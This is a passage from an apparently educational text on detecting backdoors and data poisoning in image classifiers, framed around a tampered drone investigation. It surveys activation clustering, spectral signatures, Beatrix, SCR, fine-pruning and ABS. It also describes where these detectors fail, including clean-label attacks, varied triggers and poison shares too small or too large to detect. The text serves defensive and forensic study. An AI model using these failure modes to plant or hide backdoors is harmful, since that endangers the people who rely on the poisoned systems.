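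They also propose a way to separate the concepts, which assumes that different concepts reach the neuron through different neurons in the previous layer. Suppose the neuron has three incoming weights, 2, 1 and 1. A picture of a dog gives the three neurons before it activations of 1.0, 0.1 and 0.2, and a picture of a violin gives 0.1, 2.0 and 0.1. Multiplying each activation by its weight gives contributions of 2.0, 0.1 and 0.2 for the dog, and 0.2, 2.0 and 0.1 for the violin. Both add up to 2.3, so the neuron's activation is the same for both pictures, but the dog's total comes almost entirely from the first input and the violin's from the second. The method treats each picture's contributions as a vector, scales the vectors to the same length, groups similar ones, and replaces the neuron with one smaller unit per group. The weights of the smaller units add up to the original weights, so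 the network's output doesn't change. The method requires access to the weights, so an investigator with only grey-box access can't use it.

Several neurons can also respond to the same thing. *VisionLogic* (2025) describes both patterns in two common types of network, ResNet and the vision transformer. Pictures linked to one feature often showed bird beaks, from species as different as jays and vultures. Different features could also correspond to the same visual concept. So 25 groups that agree on the number 10 are not 25 independent pieces of evidence.

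A neuron's top images also depend on the collection they come from. If nobody in the investigator's footage wears a red jacket, the top images can't show that the network responds to red jackets. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) addresses part of this problem with a bootstrap, which repeatedly draws new collections at random from the available pictures and checks whether a neuron's apparent concept stays the same. This gives a set of possible concepts for each neuron, with a stated probability that the set contains the true one. The bootstrap protects against conclusions that rest on a few pictures that were in the collection by chance, but it can't reveal a response to something that never appears in the footage.

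Pictures of the same thing usually have other features in common. If the player with number 10 spends most of the match on the left wing, her pictures share a stretch of sideline, an advertising board and the angle of the sun. Six frames taken within a few seconds share nearly everything. The neuron may respond to this shared background, as with the cows and the grass. *VITAL* (2025) lists grass among the top five concepts that an automatic method found for the class "rabbit" in a ResNet50 network.

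The top images also give no information about the rest of the ranking. In an invented example, 30 of 800 pictures show the player wearing number 10, and a neuron's six top images are all among them, giving a perfect feature consistency of 100. But a cut-off low enough to include 24 of the 30 also lets in 90 pictures of other players, so nearly four out of five pictures above the cut-off show someone else. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) argues that a good explanation of a neuron should describe both which inputs activate it strongly and which do not, and six top images address only the first of these.

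*Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (2020) found this problem in real networks. It compared several measures of how selective neurons are in AlexNet, an early image classifier, and checked neurons in VGG-16 and GoogLeNet that earlier researchers had described as object detectors. Even the most selective neurons missed many pictures of their object, responded to many pictures without it, or both. Two of the measures overstated selectivity. One was precision, the share of strongly activating pictures that belong to the class, which is close to feature consistency. The other compares mean activations between classes, much like the characteristic-feature rule. These networks are old, but Bağcı and colleagues found mixed neurons in newer models, which suggests the problem persists.

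Neurons that detect a feature unreliably can still be evidence of tampering. If a clean referee-tracking network has no neurons that favour the number 10, a suspect network with 25 groups of neurons that do is unusual, even if each group also responds to other players. The investigator can report that these neurons favour pictures of the number 10, but not that they detect it.

### How well people read top images and synthetic ones

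Besides ranking real pictures by how strongly they activate a neuron, researchers can generate a synthetic one that activates it strongly, called a feature visualisation. They start with random noise and use gradients to change the pixels step by step until the neuron's activation is very high. This requires white-box access. The result may show patterns that no real picture in the collection contains, which would be useful if the collection lacks the attacker's target.

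*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020) tested how well real and synthetic pictures help people predict what activates part of a network. Participants saw pictures that strongly activated that part and chose which of two new pictures would also activate it strongly. They were right 92% of the time with real pictures and 82% with synthetic ones, where guessing would give 50%. They were also faster and more confident with real pictures. With only one synthetic picture, accuracy fell to 65%.

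The 92% is encouraging, but participants only had to recognise another picture that strongly activates the neuron, not name what activates it. A participant who thinks a neuron responds to a player's number 10, when it actually responds to the sideline behind the player, will still choose correctly as long as the two appear together.

Later work was more critical of synthetic pictures. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) tested whether an ordinary network processes them as it processes real ones. They used the final layer of Inception-V1, where each neuron stands for a known class, and compared the activations that a synthetic "cat" and real cats produce in every earlier layer. A score of 1 meant the activations were as similar as those for two real pictures of the same class, and 0 meant they were only as similar as those for real pictures of different classes.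 Through roughly the first two thirds of the network, the synthetic pictures scored close to 0, so the activations for a synthetic cat resembled those for real cats about as little as the activations for a pizza do. Scores rose only in the last third.

Geirhos and colleagues also proved a more general limit. Even if someone knows which pictures give a neuron its highest and lowest activations, and what those activations are, the best guess of its activation for a new picture may be no better than the midpoint between them. This is because there is always another possible neuron with the same extremes that behaves very differently in between. The proof covers neural networks in general and piecewise linear functions, which include networks built from ReLU. Extremes therefore can't be guaranteed to reveal a neuron's behaviour, but they may still be useful in practice, and the 92% suggests that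 they often help. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using feature visualisations to explore a network but not to confirm a conclusion, and always alongside real pictures.

Newer methods have not removed the problem. *VITAL* proposes a method meant to be easier to understand, and gives four examples in which an earlier method, MACO, produced pictures that strongly activated neurons for unrelated concepts. In a forensic case, synthetic pictures are most useful for suggesting which real pictures to collect next.

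### Five hundred chances of a coincidence

An investigator who inspects 500 groups has 500 chances to find a row that agrees by accident. Vanderplas, Carriquiry and Hofmann (2024), in *Hidden multiple comparisons increase forensic error rates*, describe the same problem in examinations of cut wires. To match a wire to a tool, an examiner slides it along a test cut until the scratches line up, and every position is another comparison. Even a simple case with a 2 mm wire and a 15 mm blade involves at least 15 of them. If each comparison has a probability *e* of a false match and the comparisons are independent, the probability of at least one false match in *n* comparisons is

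1 − (1 − e)ⁿ

Suppose, purely for illustration, that each group has a 0.1% chance of six top images that share a suspicious feature by coincidence:

- **One group:** 0.1%
- **500 independent groups:** 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.39, or about 39%
- **Three sets of layers with 500 groups each:** 1 − 0.999¹⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.78, or about 78%

To keep the chance below 10% for 500 groups, the rate for each group would have to be about 1 in 4,700 or lower.

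Nobody knows the true rate for a new case. Luck alone would almost never produce a full row. If 3% of pictures show the number 10, six random pictures will all show it less than once in a billion draws. A false row is more likely to come from a neuron that responds to something innocent that goes with the number, such as orange shirts or one corner of the pitch. Groups that respond to similar things are also not independent, so the chance of at least one false row is usually lower than the formula gives. But false rows then tend to appear several at a time, which looks like confirmation.

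The clean RefTrack networks scored 0.0, so chance agreement on the victim's number must have been rare in that footage. But Schneider and Breitinger counted only one feature, which they knew in advance. They acknowledge that six pictures can share several features and that the investigator has to decide which are relevant. An investigator who would accept the victim's number, hair colour, boots or usual position on the pitch has many more ways to find a match by chance.

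A large search also makes close false matches more likely. Vanderplas and colleagues give the example of Brandon Mayfield, whom investigators wrongly accused after the 2004 Madrid train bombings. One cause was the size of the fingerprint database, which was large enough to contain an unusually close print from the wrong person.

Expectations can also distort the reading. An investigator who knows that the drone hit number 10 may see a 10 in a blurred 16, or count five out of six pictures as agreement. *Shifting decision thresholds can undermine the probative value and legal utility*, an article on forensic pattern matching, warns that examiners tend to rely on information from police and prosecutors, which may be incomplete or slanted. If examiners lower their standard of proof because the other evidence looks strong, they put innocent suspects at greater risk. The article says they should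 at least disclose that they lowered it.

### Checking a suspicious neuron

Blind judging reduces the influence of expectations. Someone who doesn't know the victim's number or the details of the incident writes down what the images in each row have in common. If a reference network is available, its rows can be mixed in so that the judge doesn't know which network a row came from. The investigator decides beforehand what will count as agreement and compares the notes with the incident only afterwards. Blind judging doesn't correct for the number of rows examined, so the report should state how many groups, layers and possible features the investigator considered. Vanderplas and colleagues similarly ask examiners who search databases to report how many entries they searched, how many results came back, and how many they examined by hand.

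Held-out images correct for the number of rows searched. The investigator sets some pictures aside, uses the rest to find a suspicious neuron, and then tests only that neuron on the pictures they set aside. Because they test only one neuron, a 0.1% chance of accidental agreement stays at 0.1%. They can also measure how many pictures of the number 10 activate the neuron and how many other pictures do. The held-out pictures should come from a different match, since frames from the same match share light, pitch and advertising boards. Even then, a player's hair and boots may stay the same, so this test can't always show whether the neuron responds to the number or to the player wearing it.

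Counterfactual images can show which feature a neuron responds to, and the test needs only grey-box access. The investigator edits a picture so that only the suspected feature changes, for example by turning the 10 on a player's back into a 16, and compares the activations before and after. They then put the 10 on another player. If the activation follows the number from one player to the other, the neuron responds to the number and not to the first player's hair or the sideline. As a control, they edit the sponsor's logo in the same way, because traces of the editing could also change the activation.

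*How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021) shows one way to combine this with blind judging. Volunteers saw pictures that strongly activated a neuron, then predicted which of two altered pictures would activate it more. An investigator can record such predictions before measuring anything, so that the results can contradict a wrong explanation. If the predictions are correct, the investigator knows what the neuron responds to, but still has to switch the neuron off to find out whether it makes the drone drop.

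## Finding poisoned training images by how their activations group

The methods so far work only if the investigator has a picture that exposes the tampering. An investigator who recovers the drone's training images will have any that the attacker poisoned. But there may be tens of thousands of images, and a trigger can be as small as one pixel. The suspect network's activations can help find the poisoned ones.

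### Two reasons for one label

Suppose an attacker adds a badge to photographs of people and labels them "helipad". The network labels a genuine helipad correctly because it detects the helipad's markings, but it gives a poisoned picture the same label because it detects a person and a badge. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, reasoned that this difference should appear in the activations, with the pictures labelled "helipad" forming two groups in the penultimate layer.

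Grouping activations works only if the investigator has the training images, including the poisoned ones, and there are enough poisoned images to form a group. The activations of poisoned and clean images must also differ enough to separate, which some attackers deliberately prevent. Grey-box access to the penultimate layer is enough for the grouping itself, since the distances between images' activations don't depend on the order of the values.

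### Activation clustering

Chen and colleagues proposed the following procedure:

1. Run every training image through the network and record its penultimate-layer activations.
2. Sort the images by label and treat each class separately.
3. Reduce each image's activations to ten numbers with independent component analysis, which looks for directions along which the data vary independently of one another.
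4. Split the class into two clusters with k-means, so that each image lies close to the centre of its own cluster.
5. Decide whether either cluster is poisoned.

The third step is there because near and far points become hard to tell apart when each has hundreds of coordinates. Six or fourteen components worked about as well as ten.

The last step is the difficult one, because k-means returns two clusters whether or not anyone has poisoned the class. Chen and colleagues suggest three ways to judge the clusters, one of which is to compare their sizes. A clean class tends to split fairly evenly, while a class with 15% poisoned images should split 15 to 85. The investigator decides what share an attacker could plausibly have poisoned and flags any cluster of that size or smaller.

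Another is the silhouette score, which measures how well two clusters fit the data. An image's score is (b − a) / max(a, b), where *a* is its mean distance to the rest of its own cluster and *b* is its mean distance to the other cluster. An average score near 1 means the images form two distinct groups, and an average near 0 means the split is arbitrary.

The investigator can also train a new network without the suspicious cluster and use it to classify the pictures left out. Suppose those pictures were labelled "helipad", and the new network classifies 180 of them as "person" and 6 as "helipad". The score is the number that keep their label divided by the number in the most common other class, which gives 6/180, or about 0.03. Chen and colleagues treat a score below 1 as a sign of poisoning. The most common other class, in this case "person", also shows where the poisoned pictures came from.

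They tested the method on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and LISA, a set of traffic signs filmed from a car. To poison MNIST, they inverted a few pixels in the corner of some digits and labelled each as the next digit up. With 10% of the images poisoned, clustering the activations separated poisoned from genuine images with 99.97% accuracy. Clustering the raw pixels was only 58.6% accurate, so the separation comes mostly from what the network has learned. To poison LISA, they added an image of a sticky note to stop signs and labelled them as speed limit signs. Clustering the activations produced no errors with 15% or 33% poisoned.

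Chen and colleagues compared the three tests on poisoned and clean versions of nine image classes. The next table gives the results.

| Test | Poisoned classes | Clean classes |
|---|---|---|
| Share of images in the smaller cluster | 15–29% | 30–47% |
| Silhouette score | 0.09–0.33 | 0.08–0.11 |
| Relabelling score | 0–0.13 | 3.5–23.7 |

Relabelling is the only method that leaves a wide gap between the two columns. Chen and colleagues recommend it, though it requires training another network. It also relies on the attacker having mislabelled the pictures. In a clean-label attack, the attacker adds the trigger to pictures of real helipads and keeps their correct label, so the new network would probably classify them as helipads too, and the cluster would appear clean.

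A person can also inspect the images in a cluster. Chen and colleagues made a mosaic from one cluster labelled as speed limits, and it showed stop signs with notes stuck on them. For an investigation, such images are better evidence than any of the three scores.

### Spectral signatures

In the same year, Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, proposed scoring each image instead of splitting the class. They arrange the activations for one class in a matrix with a row for each image and subtract each column's mean. They then find the matrix's top singular vector, *v*, which is the direction along which the images vary most. The score of image *i* is

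s_i = ((a_i − ā) · v)²

where a_i is the image's list of activations and ā is the class mean. If the poisoned images lie far from the genuine ones, the direction of greatest variation runs roughly from one group to the other, so the poisoned images get high scores.

Here is an invented example with two neurons and eight pictures, all labelled "helipad". Both neurons have a mean of 3.

| Picture | Activations | After subtracting the means | Squared distance from the mean | Score |
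|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helipad A | 0, 4 | −3, 1 | 10 | 2 |
| Helipad B | 4, 0 | 1, −3 | 10 | 2 |
| Helipad C | 1, 3 | −2, 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Helipad D | 3, 1 | 0, −2 | 4 | 2 |
| Helipad E | 2, 3 | −1, 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Helipad F | 3, 2 | 0, −1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Person with badge 1 | 5, 6 | 2, 3 | 13 | **12.5** |
| Person with badge 2 | 6, 5 | 3, 2 | 13 | **12.5** |

The pictures vary most along the diagonal on which both activations rise together, so *v* is (1, 1)/√2. The score for the first person is (2 + 3)²/2 = 12.5. The people score about six times as high as helipads A and B, even though their squared distances from the mean are similar (13 against 10).

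Tran and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 with a residual network, adding 250 or 500 poisoned images to a class of 5,000. The method removed every poisoned image in nine of the 16 main runs they report, and left 57 of 250 in the worst run. After they retrained the network on the remaining images, the backdoor worked about as rarely as in a network trained without poisoned images.

Removing poisoned images is easier than identifying them. The investigator must supply an upper limit on the number of poisoned images, and the method then discards one and a half times that number from every class. With a limit of 250 and ten classes, it discards 375 images per class, or 3,750 in total, and at least 93% of them are not poisoned. It would discard just as many from a clean training set. Losing those images is acceptable for someone cleaning their data, but an investigator can only use the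 method's ranking to decide which images to look at first.

### What later methods repaired

K-means struggles when one cluster is much larger than the other. *Universal Detection of Backdoor Attacks via Density-based Clustering and Centroids Analysis* (Guo, Tondi and Barni, 2023) replaces it with DBSCAN, which finds dense regions by counting each point's neighbours within a fixed distance. DBSCAN joins points that have enough neighbours into clusters and leaves isolated points out. A small, dense group can therefore form its own cluster next to a very large one, and the number of clusters doesn't have to be two. Chen and colleagues had also tried DBSCAN and preferred k-means for speed and accuracy, but at least 9% of the data in each of their poisoned classes was poisoned.

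Guo and colleagues also judge clusters differently. They compute the difference between the cluster's mean activations and those of a few verified pictures of the same class. They then add this difference to the activations of genuine pictures from other classes and let the rest of the network classify the result. If the network now classifies both car parks and people as "helipad", the pictures in the cluster probably contain a trigger. Unlike Chen and colleagues' three tests, this one checks how the difference affects the network's classifications.

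Spectral signatures fail if genuine pictures differ more from one another, for example in lighting, than they differ from the poisoned ones, because the top singular vector then follows the lighting. SPECTRE, a method from 2021, first whitens the activations, which means rescaling them so that genuine pictures vary equally in every direction. This requires the covariance of the genuine pictures, meaning how strongly each pair of activations varies together, which SPECTRE has to estimate from a set that includes poisoned pictures. *Towards a Defense Against Federated Backdoor Attacks Under Continuous Training* (2022) explains that an ordinary estimate is not good enough because whitening with it makes all the pictures together vary equally in every direction. This also shrinks the difference that the poisoned images cause, so the top direction becomes arbitrary. SPECTRE uses a robust estimate,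 which limits the influence of a minority of unusual points.

SCAn, also from 2021, separates each image's activations into a part shared by its class and a part that varies within the class. It assumes that this variation follows the same pattern in every class, and tests whether a class's activations fit two groups better than one.

Clustering, SPECTRE and SCAn all look for a difference between group averages. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *The "Beatrix" Resurrections*, found that this difference becomes less informative when the attacker uses a different trigger for every picture. Their method, Beatrix, uses correlations between channels instead. Suppose two channels each have four positions. For a genuine picture of a helipad, both output 2, 0, 2, 0. For a poisoned picture, the first outputs 2, 0, 2, 0 and the second 0, 2, 0, 2. Each channel's mean is 1 in both pictures. But multiplying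 the two channels' outputs at each position and adding the products gives 8 for the helipad and 0 for the poisoned picture. A table of these sums for every pair of channels is called a Gram matrix, and Beatrix flags pictures whose matrices deviate from those of verified pictures of the same class.

When triggers varied in this way, Beatrix reached an F1 score of 91.1%, compared with 36.9% for the best earlier method. F1 combines the share of poisoned images that a method catches with the share of flagged images that are actually poisoned. Guo and colleagues later found that Beatrix fails when the layer has more than about 9,000 activations.

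### A comparison from 2026

In *SCR*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared their new detector, also called SCR, with eight existing ones, using up to twelve attacks on each of three image collections. SCR needs 30 verified pictures of each class. For every training image, it finds the weighted average of the verified pictures' activations that comes closest to the image's own activations, then subtracts it to leave the part that the average doesn't match. SCR then looks for a class in which many of these remainders point in the same direction, and flags the images that lie furthest along that direction.

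The table gives the share of poisoned images each method caught and, after the slash, the share of genuine images it wrongly flagged, averaged over the attacks.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCAn | 40.0% / 0.0% | 65.9% / 0.0% | 65.7% / 0.0% |
| Beatrix | 81.2% / 3.9% | 37.4% / 3.7% | 53.7% / 10.6% |
| SPECTRE | 86.0% / 3.1% | 65.6% / 0.6% | 66.1% / 0.3% |
| SCR | 99.7% / 2.0% | 99.9% / 0.4% | 99.8% / 0.2% |

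On every dataset, each of the eight existing detectors failed badly against at least one attack. SPECTRE's figures overstate its performance, because Yang and colleagues gave it the attacker's target class and the number of poisoned images. SCAn tended to either work well or fail completely, which its average doesn't show. On CIFAR-10, it missed the poisoned class completely in seven of twelve attacks, and in the other five it caught at least 90% of the poisoned images with no false alarms. An investigator might prefer that to a method that always flags something.

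SCR's results are by far the best, but they come from its inventors. Its false alarms are also a bigger problem than a 2% rate makes them seem. In one attack on CIFAR-10, it caught 491 of 500 poisoned images but also flagged about 500 of the 49,500 genuine ones, so about half of the images it flagged were genuine. It flagged nothing in the three collections without poisoning, but this depends on a step that compares classes with one another and assumes that the attacker targeted only one. Without this step, SCR flagged between 47% and 63% of genuine images.

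The comparison leaves out both methods from 2018, although people still use them. *SCRUB-FL* (2026), a system for networks that several parties train together, treats an image as suspicious if either method flags it. *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection in Healthcare Imaging* (Tamang, 2026) tested both on chest X-rays and CIFAR-10, with a white square in the corner as the trigger. On the X-rays, clustering caught at least 99.5% of poisoned images on average at every poisoning rate. The CIFAR-10 results were more mixed and are relevant to the hard cases below.

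### Classes with natural subgroups

Genuine images of one class may form two groups without any attacker, such as helipads on hospital roofs and helipads in snow. Chen and colleagues tested clustering on a varied class by merging the digits 7, 8 and 9 and poisoning the merged class with 4s, 5s and 6s. Clustering still separated poisoned from genuine images with 99.9% accuracy. It also made no mistakes on a class of warning signs that ranged from pedestrian crossings to dips in the road. Tran and colleagues merged cats and dogs into "pets" and added poisoned images of cars with a trigger. Their method removed every poisoned image in all eight runs.

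These results show that natural subgroups need not hide a poisoned group, but a clean class with subgroups may still be mistaken for a poisoned one. The clean version of the merged digit class split 30 to 70, and so did the ordinary digit 4. Tamang's version of activation clustering flags any cluster that holds up to 35% of its class, so it would have flagged splits like these.

Tamang found such false alarms on CIFAR-10. In two of five training runs on entirely clean data, clustering flagged 1,731 and 1,499 of the 50,000 images. The other three runs, which differed only in their random starting point, gave no false alarms. Tamang suspects that natural subgroups caused the false alarms but did not confirm this. The counts would fit a single class of 5,000 images splitting 35 to 65 in one run and 30 to 70 in the other, just inside the limit. An investigator can't rule out a false alarm for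 a drone whose network was trained only once, but can retrain the network on the same images several times and see whether the cluster persists.

Relabelling gives some protection, since a new network should still recognise most of the clean pictures left out of its training. But if the cluster contains every snow-covered helipad in the training set, the new network may classify them as something else, and the manufacturer's legitimate update would look like an attack. Guo and colleagues' test is better suited to this case, because adding "snow" to a picture of a car park shouldn't make the network classify it as a helipad.

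Subgroups are also a problem for detecting enhancement tampering, which needs no trigger. Chen and colleagues think their method works because a poisoned image resembles its original class, which the network has learned to distinguish from the attacker's chosen one. The 7s, 8s and 9s were much less well separated, presumably because training never required the network to distinguish them. If the drone has no separate class for people, its network doesn't have to distinguish the victim from a helipad either. The two look so different that their activations may form separate groups anyway, but none of these experiments tested this.

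### Very few poisoned images

K-means chooses the split that most reduces the total squared distance between images and their cluster centres. Suppose a class has *n* genuine images, whose activations follow a bell curve with standard deviation *s* along their widest direction, and *m* poisoned images at a distance *D* from the genuine mean. Cutting the genuine images through the middle saves about 0.64·n·s². Separating the poisoned ones saves about m·D². K-means therefore isolates the poisoned images only if

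m · D² > 0.64 · n · s²

In a class with 5,000 genuine images, k-means can separate 500 poisoned ones only if they lie about 2.5 standard deviations or more away. The required distance rises to about 8 standard deviations for 50 poisoned images and 25 for 5. At smaller distances, k-means splits the genuine images into two halves and the class looks clean.

Spectral signatures have a similar limit. Tran and colleagues proved that the method's scores separate the clean and poisoned groups almost completely if the squared distance between their means is at least 6σ²/ε, where ε is the poisoned share of the class and σ² is the largest variance of either group in any direction. The guarantee therefore requires a distance of about 8σ when 10% of the class is poisoned and 24σ when 1% is, though the method may still work at smaller distances. Ma and colleagues quote an estimate by SCAn's inventors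 that it needs about 50 images with the trigger to be reliable.

An attacker can't keep reducing the number of poisoned images, because the network needs enough of them to learn the backdoor. Chen and colleagues couldn't implant their backdoor in the traffic-sign network when they poisoned 10% or less of the class. But a partly learned backdoor can still be dangerous. In the run where Tran and colleagues' method missed 57 of 250 poisoned images, the trigger had worked on 74% of test pictures before the clean-up.

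### A class that is half poisoned or more

Tamang's CIFAR-10 results show how detection changes as the poisoned share grows. The spectral column gives the probability that a poisoned image ranks above a genuine one; random guessing would give 0.5. Tamang ranks images within each class, so even a perfect method couldn't reach 1. The last column gives the highest possible value, calculated from the class sizes.

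| Share of training set poisoned | Share of the attacker's chosen class | Attack success rate | Poisoned images caught by clustering | Spectral ranking | Best possible ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9% | 91.7% | 91.6% | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| 5% | 33% | 96.5% | 96.0% | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| 10% | 50% | 97.2% | 0% | 0.55 | 0.78 |

At 10%, the backdoor worked almost perfectly and both methods failed. Clustering flagged nothing, probably because neither cluster was below the 35% limit. The clusters may still have separated the poisoned images from the clean ones, but Tamang didn't check.

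Tamang does not explain the spectral failure, but the scoring formula can account for it. If a fraction ε of the class is poisoned, the class mean lies ε of the way from the genuine group's mean to the poisoned group's. With 9% poisoned, the poisoned images are ten times as far from the class mean as the genuine ones. With 50%, the two groups are equally far from it on opposite sides, and squaring the projection removes the sign that would tell them apart. Above 50%, the genuine images score higher. Tran and colleagues' proof accordingly requires the poisoned share to be below one half. An investigator could keep the sign and look at a mosaic of images from each end of the ranking.

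Yang and colleagues' results on CIFAR-100 show the same weakness in SPECTRE. CIFAR-100 has only 500 training images per class, so poisoning 5% of the whole set adds 2,500 images to one class. SPECTRE was given the class and the number of poisoned images, but it caught only between 82% and 83% of them in each of the three attacks of this size. Picking 2,500 of the class's 3,000 images at random would have caught 83%. SCR caught more than 99%, presumably because it compares each image with verified images instead of the class's own average.

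Another method, Cluster Impurity, also works when most of a class is poisoned. As Guo and colleagues describe it, the investigator blurs the images in each cluster and checks whether the network then classifies them differently. This works only if blurring destroys the trigger and the attacker mislabelled the images.

### If the training set has been deleted

These methods need the training images to show which ones the attacker poisoned. An owner could also hand over a copy of the training set with the poisoned images removed, and its classes would look clean because only clean images remained.

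Other pictures can sometimes replace the training images. Høyheim, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Eliminating Neural Network Backdoors Through Active Paths*, cluster how much each input contributes to a network's output. They note that any data will do if some of it contains the trigger. In their experiments, it was enough for 1% of the data to contain it, though the data were records of network traffic, not images. For the drone, the obvious substitute is stored footage from earlier flights, which may include tests of the backdoor. Footage of the incident alone would work poorly, because a few seconds of nearly identical frames will form their own cluster whether or not they contain a trigger.

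Beatrix can check a single picture. The investigator collects verified photographs of helipads, records their Gram matrices, and compares them with those of the frame on which the drone released its parcel. If the frame's matrices differ markedly, the network classified it as a helipad based on unusual activations. That is consistent with a backdoor, but also with an adversarial sticker or an ordinary mistake. If no available picture contains the trigger, the investigator has to look for the backdoor in the network itself.

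## Finding the neurons that carry a backdoor

Suppose the drone's training images are gone and nobody knows what the trigger looks like. The investigator has white-box access to the network and a few hundred clean pictures of helipads, car parks and people.

An investigator who had the trigger could easily find the neurons that respond to it. *UNIT* (2024) compared 1,000 clean and 1,000 poisoned CIFAR-10 pictures in several ResNet18 networks. The two sets produced similar activations in a clean network, but in backdoored networks certain neurons had much higher activations for the poisoned pictures. *Backdoor Mitigation by Correcting the Distribution of Neural Activations* (2023) found the same contrast in the penultimate layer. An investigator who doesn't have the trigger has to find these neurons using clean pictures or the numbers stored in the network.

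### Neurons that stay silent on clean pictures

A neuron that responds only to the trigger stays inactive on clean pictures. In *Fine-Pruning*, Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018) use this fact to repair networks. They average the activation of each neuron (here, a whole channel) over clean pictures, then remove neurons from the last convolutional layer one by one, starting with the lowest average. They stop when accuracy on clean pictures has dropped too far.

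Suppose four neurons average 0.00, 0.02, 0.85 and 1.40 on clean pictures, and 0.00, 3.90, 0.80 and 1.35 when the trigger is present. Removing the first changes nothing, because it never responds. Removing the second disables the backdoor without reducing accuracy on clean pictures. Removing the third reduces that accuracy, so the method stops there.

Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg tried removing silent neurons from networks for faces, speech and traffic signs. They allowed accuracy to fall by about 4% and cut the attack success rate from 99% to 0% for faces, from 77% to 13% for speech and from 98% to 35% for traffic signs. The rate dropped sharply only after they had removed 68% to 82% of the neurons in the layer. Silence is therefore poor evidence of a backdoor, since engineers routinely remove many neurons from networks without backdoors to save computation, and an investigator without the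 trigger can't tell which of the silent neurons matter.

A backdoor neuron doesn't have to be silent on clean pictures either. It may respond weakly to them and strongly to the trigger, or the trigger may work by suppressing neurons that are normally active. Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg built networks in which clean and triggered inputs used the same neurons, so removing silent neurons no longer worked. They therefore recommend briefly retraining the network on clean data after the removal. On the original three backdoors, removal followed by retraining left attack success rates of 0%, 2% and 29%.

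Later tests were less favourable. In *Pre-activation Distributions Expose Backdoor Neurons*, Zheng, Tang and colleagues (2022) tested fine-pruning against seven attacks on CIFAR-10, and the attack success rate stayed above 65% for four of them. They also tried removing neurons based on the peak value in each neuron's feature map, which Cheng, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2020) had proposed as a sign of a backdoor. The rate stayed above 88% for six of the seven attacks.

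### Driving one neuron at a time

An investigator with white-box access can also set a neuron's activation directly and observe how the output changes. Liu, Lee and colleagues (2019) call this artificial brain stimulation in *ABS*. They run a clean picture through the network, then vary one neuron's activation while keeping the rest of the layer fixed, and record the class scores. In their illustration, a neuron has an activation of 20 for an ordinary picture. When they raise it to about 70, the score for the attacker's label rises from 0.1 to 1.2 and the classification changes.

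The method calculates how far each neuron can lift each label:

lift(label) = min over pictures of other classes (highest score reached − original score)

Taking the minimum means that a neuron has a large lift for a label only if it raises that label's score on every picture. The neuron's suspicion score is its largest lift for any label minus its second largest. For example, suppose one neuron raises the "helipad" score by 6 on a picture of a car park, 5 on a pond and 7 on a person. Its lift for "helipad" is 5. If its next largest lift, for another label, is 0.5, its suspicion score is 4.5. Another neuron responds to flat surfaces and has a lift of 5 for "helipad" and 4.5 for "car park", so its suspicion score is only 0.5.

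Neurons that respond to a strong natural feature can still score highly. The method therefore uses gradients to search for a pattern that drives the suspicious neuron to the dangerous value. Such a pattern is usually hard to find if the neuron responds to a natural feature, because other neurons respond to that feature too and change at the same time. If the search finds a pattern that makes the classifier give clean pictures of all classes the same label, the method reports a backdoor.

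Liu, Lee and colleagues tested Artificial Brain Stimulation (ABS) on 177 backdoored and 144 clean networks with seven architectures. Using one picture per class, it detected more than 90% of the backdoored networks in most settings. ABS assumes that a single neuron is enough to raise the score of the attacker's label and that the trigger works on pictures of any class. Some of TrojAI's triggers don't fit the second assumption because they worked on only one class of traffic sign.

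### Two populations in one neuron

Zheng and colleagues looked at pre-activations, the values that neurons compute before ReLU. For each channel, they took the highest value in the feature map. Over many pictures, these values usually form a rough bell curve. In a backdoor neuron, the values from clean and poisoned pictures form two curves with different centres.

Their test for this doesn't require knowing which pictures are poisoned. It uses differential entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is:

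h = −∫ p(z) log p(z) dz

where p(z) is the density of the pre-activations. Of all distributions with a given variance, the bell curve has the highest entropy. The investigator therefore rescales each neuron's values to a variance of one and looks for neurons with unusually low entropy. A bell curve scores about 1.42. Suppose instead that 90% of the pictures have values centred on 0 and the other 10% have values centred on 5, both with a standard deviation of 1. After rescaling, this neuron scores about 1.15. On CIFAR-10, Zheng and colleagues flagged neurons more than three standard deviations below the average of their layer.

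There is a second population to find only if the pictures include poisoned ones. The drone's investigator has only clean pictures, so they would see a single curve. But the network may contain a summary of its training pictures.

### Averages left over from training

Batch normalisation uses means and standard deviations that come from the training images, including any poisoned ones. These values stay in the model file after the owner has deleted the images, so they may hold a trace of the lost training data.

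The investigator runs clean pictures through the network, computes each channel's mean μ_c and standard deviation σ_c, and compares them with the stored values μ_s and σ_s. Zheng and colleagues measure the mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which for two bell curves is

D = ln(σ_s / σ_c) + (σ_c² + (μ_c − μ_s)²) / (2σ_s²) − 1/2

The divergence is zero when the two sets of values agree. Suppose the stored statistics for the neuron in the last example came from the same mixture. Clean pictures give a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, but the stored mean is 0.5 and the stored variance is 3.25. The divergence is then 0.59 + 0.19 − 0.5 = 0.28. If only 1% of the training images had been poisoned, it would be about 0.012. A small trigger may raise the divergence even less, because the stored values average over every position in the feature map and the trigger may affect only a few positions.

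Zheng and colleagues poisoned 10% of the training images and removed the neurons with the largest mismatches. Across the seven attacks on CIFAR-10, the attack success rate fell from 94–100% to 0.6–7%, and accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. Ten clean images were enough for three of the attacks. On Tiny ImageNet, a harder dataset with 200 classes, one attack still worked 24% of the time. All these networks were known to have backdoors, so the results don't include a false-alarm rate for clean networks.

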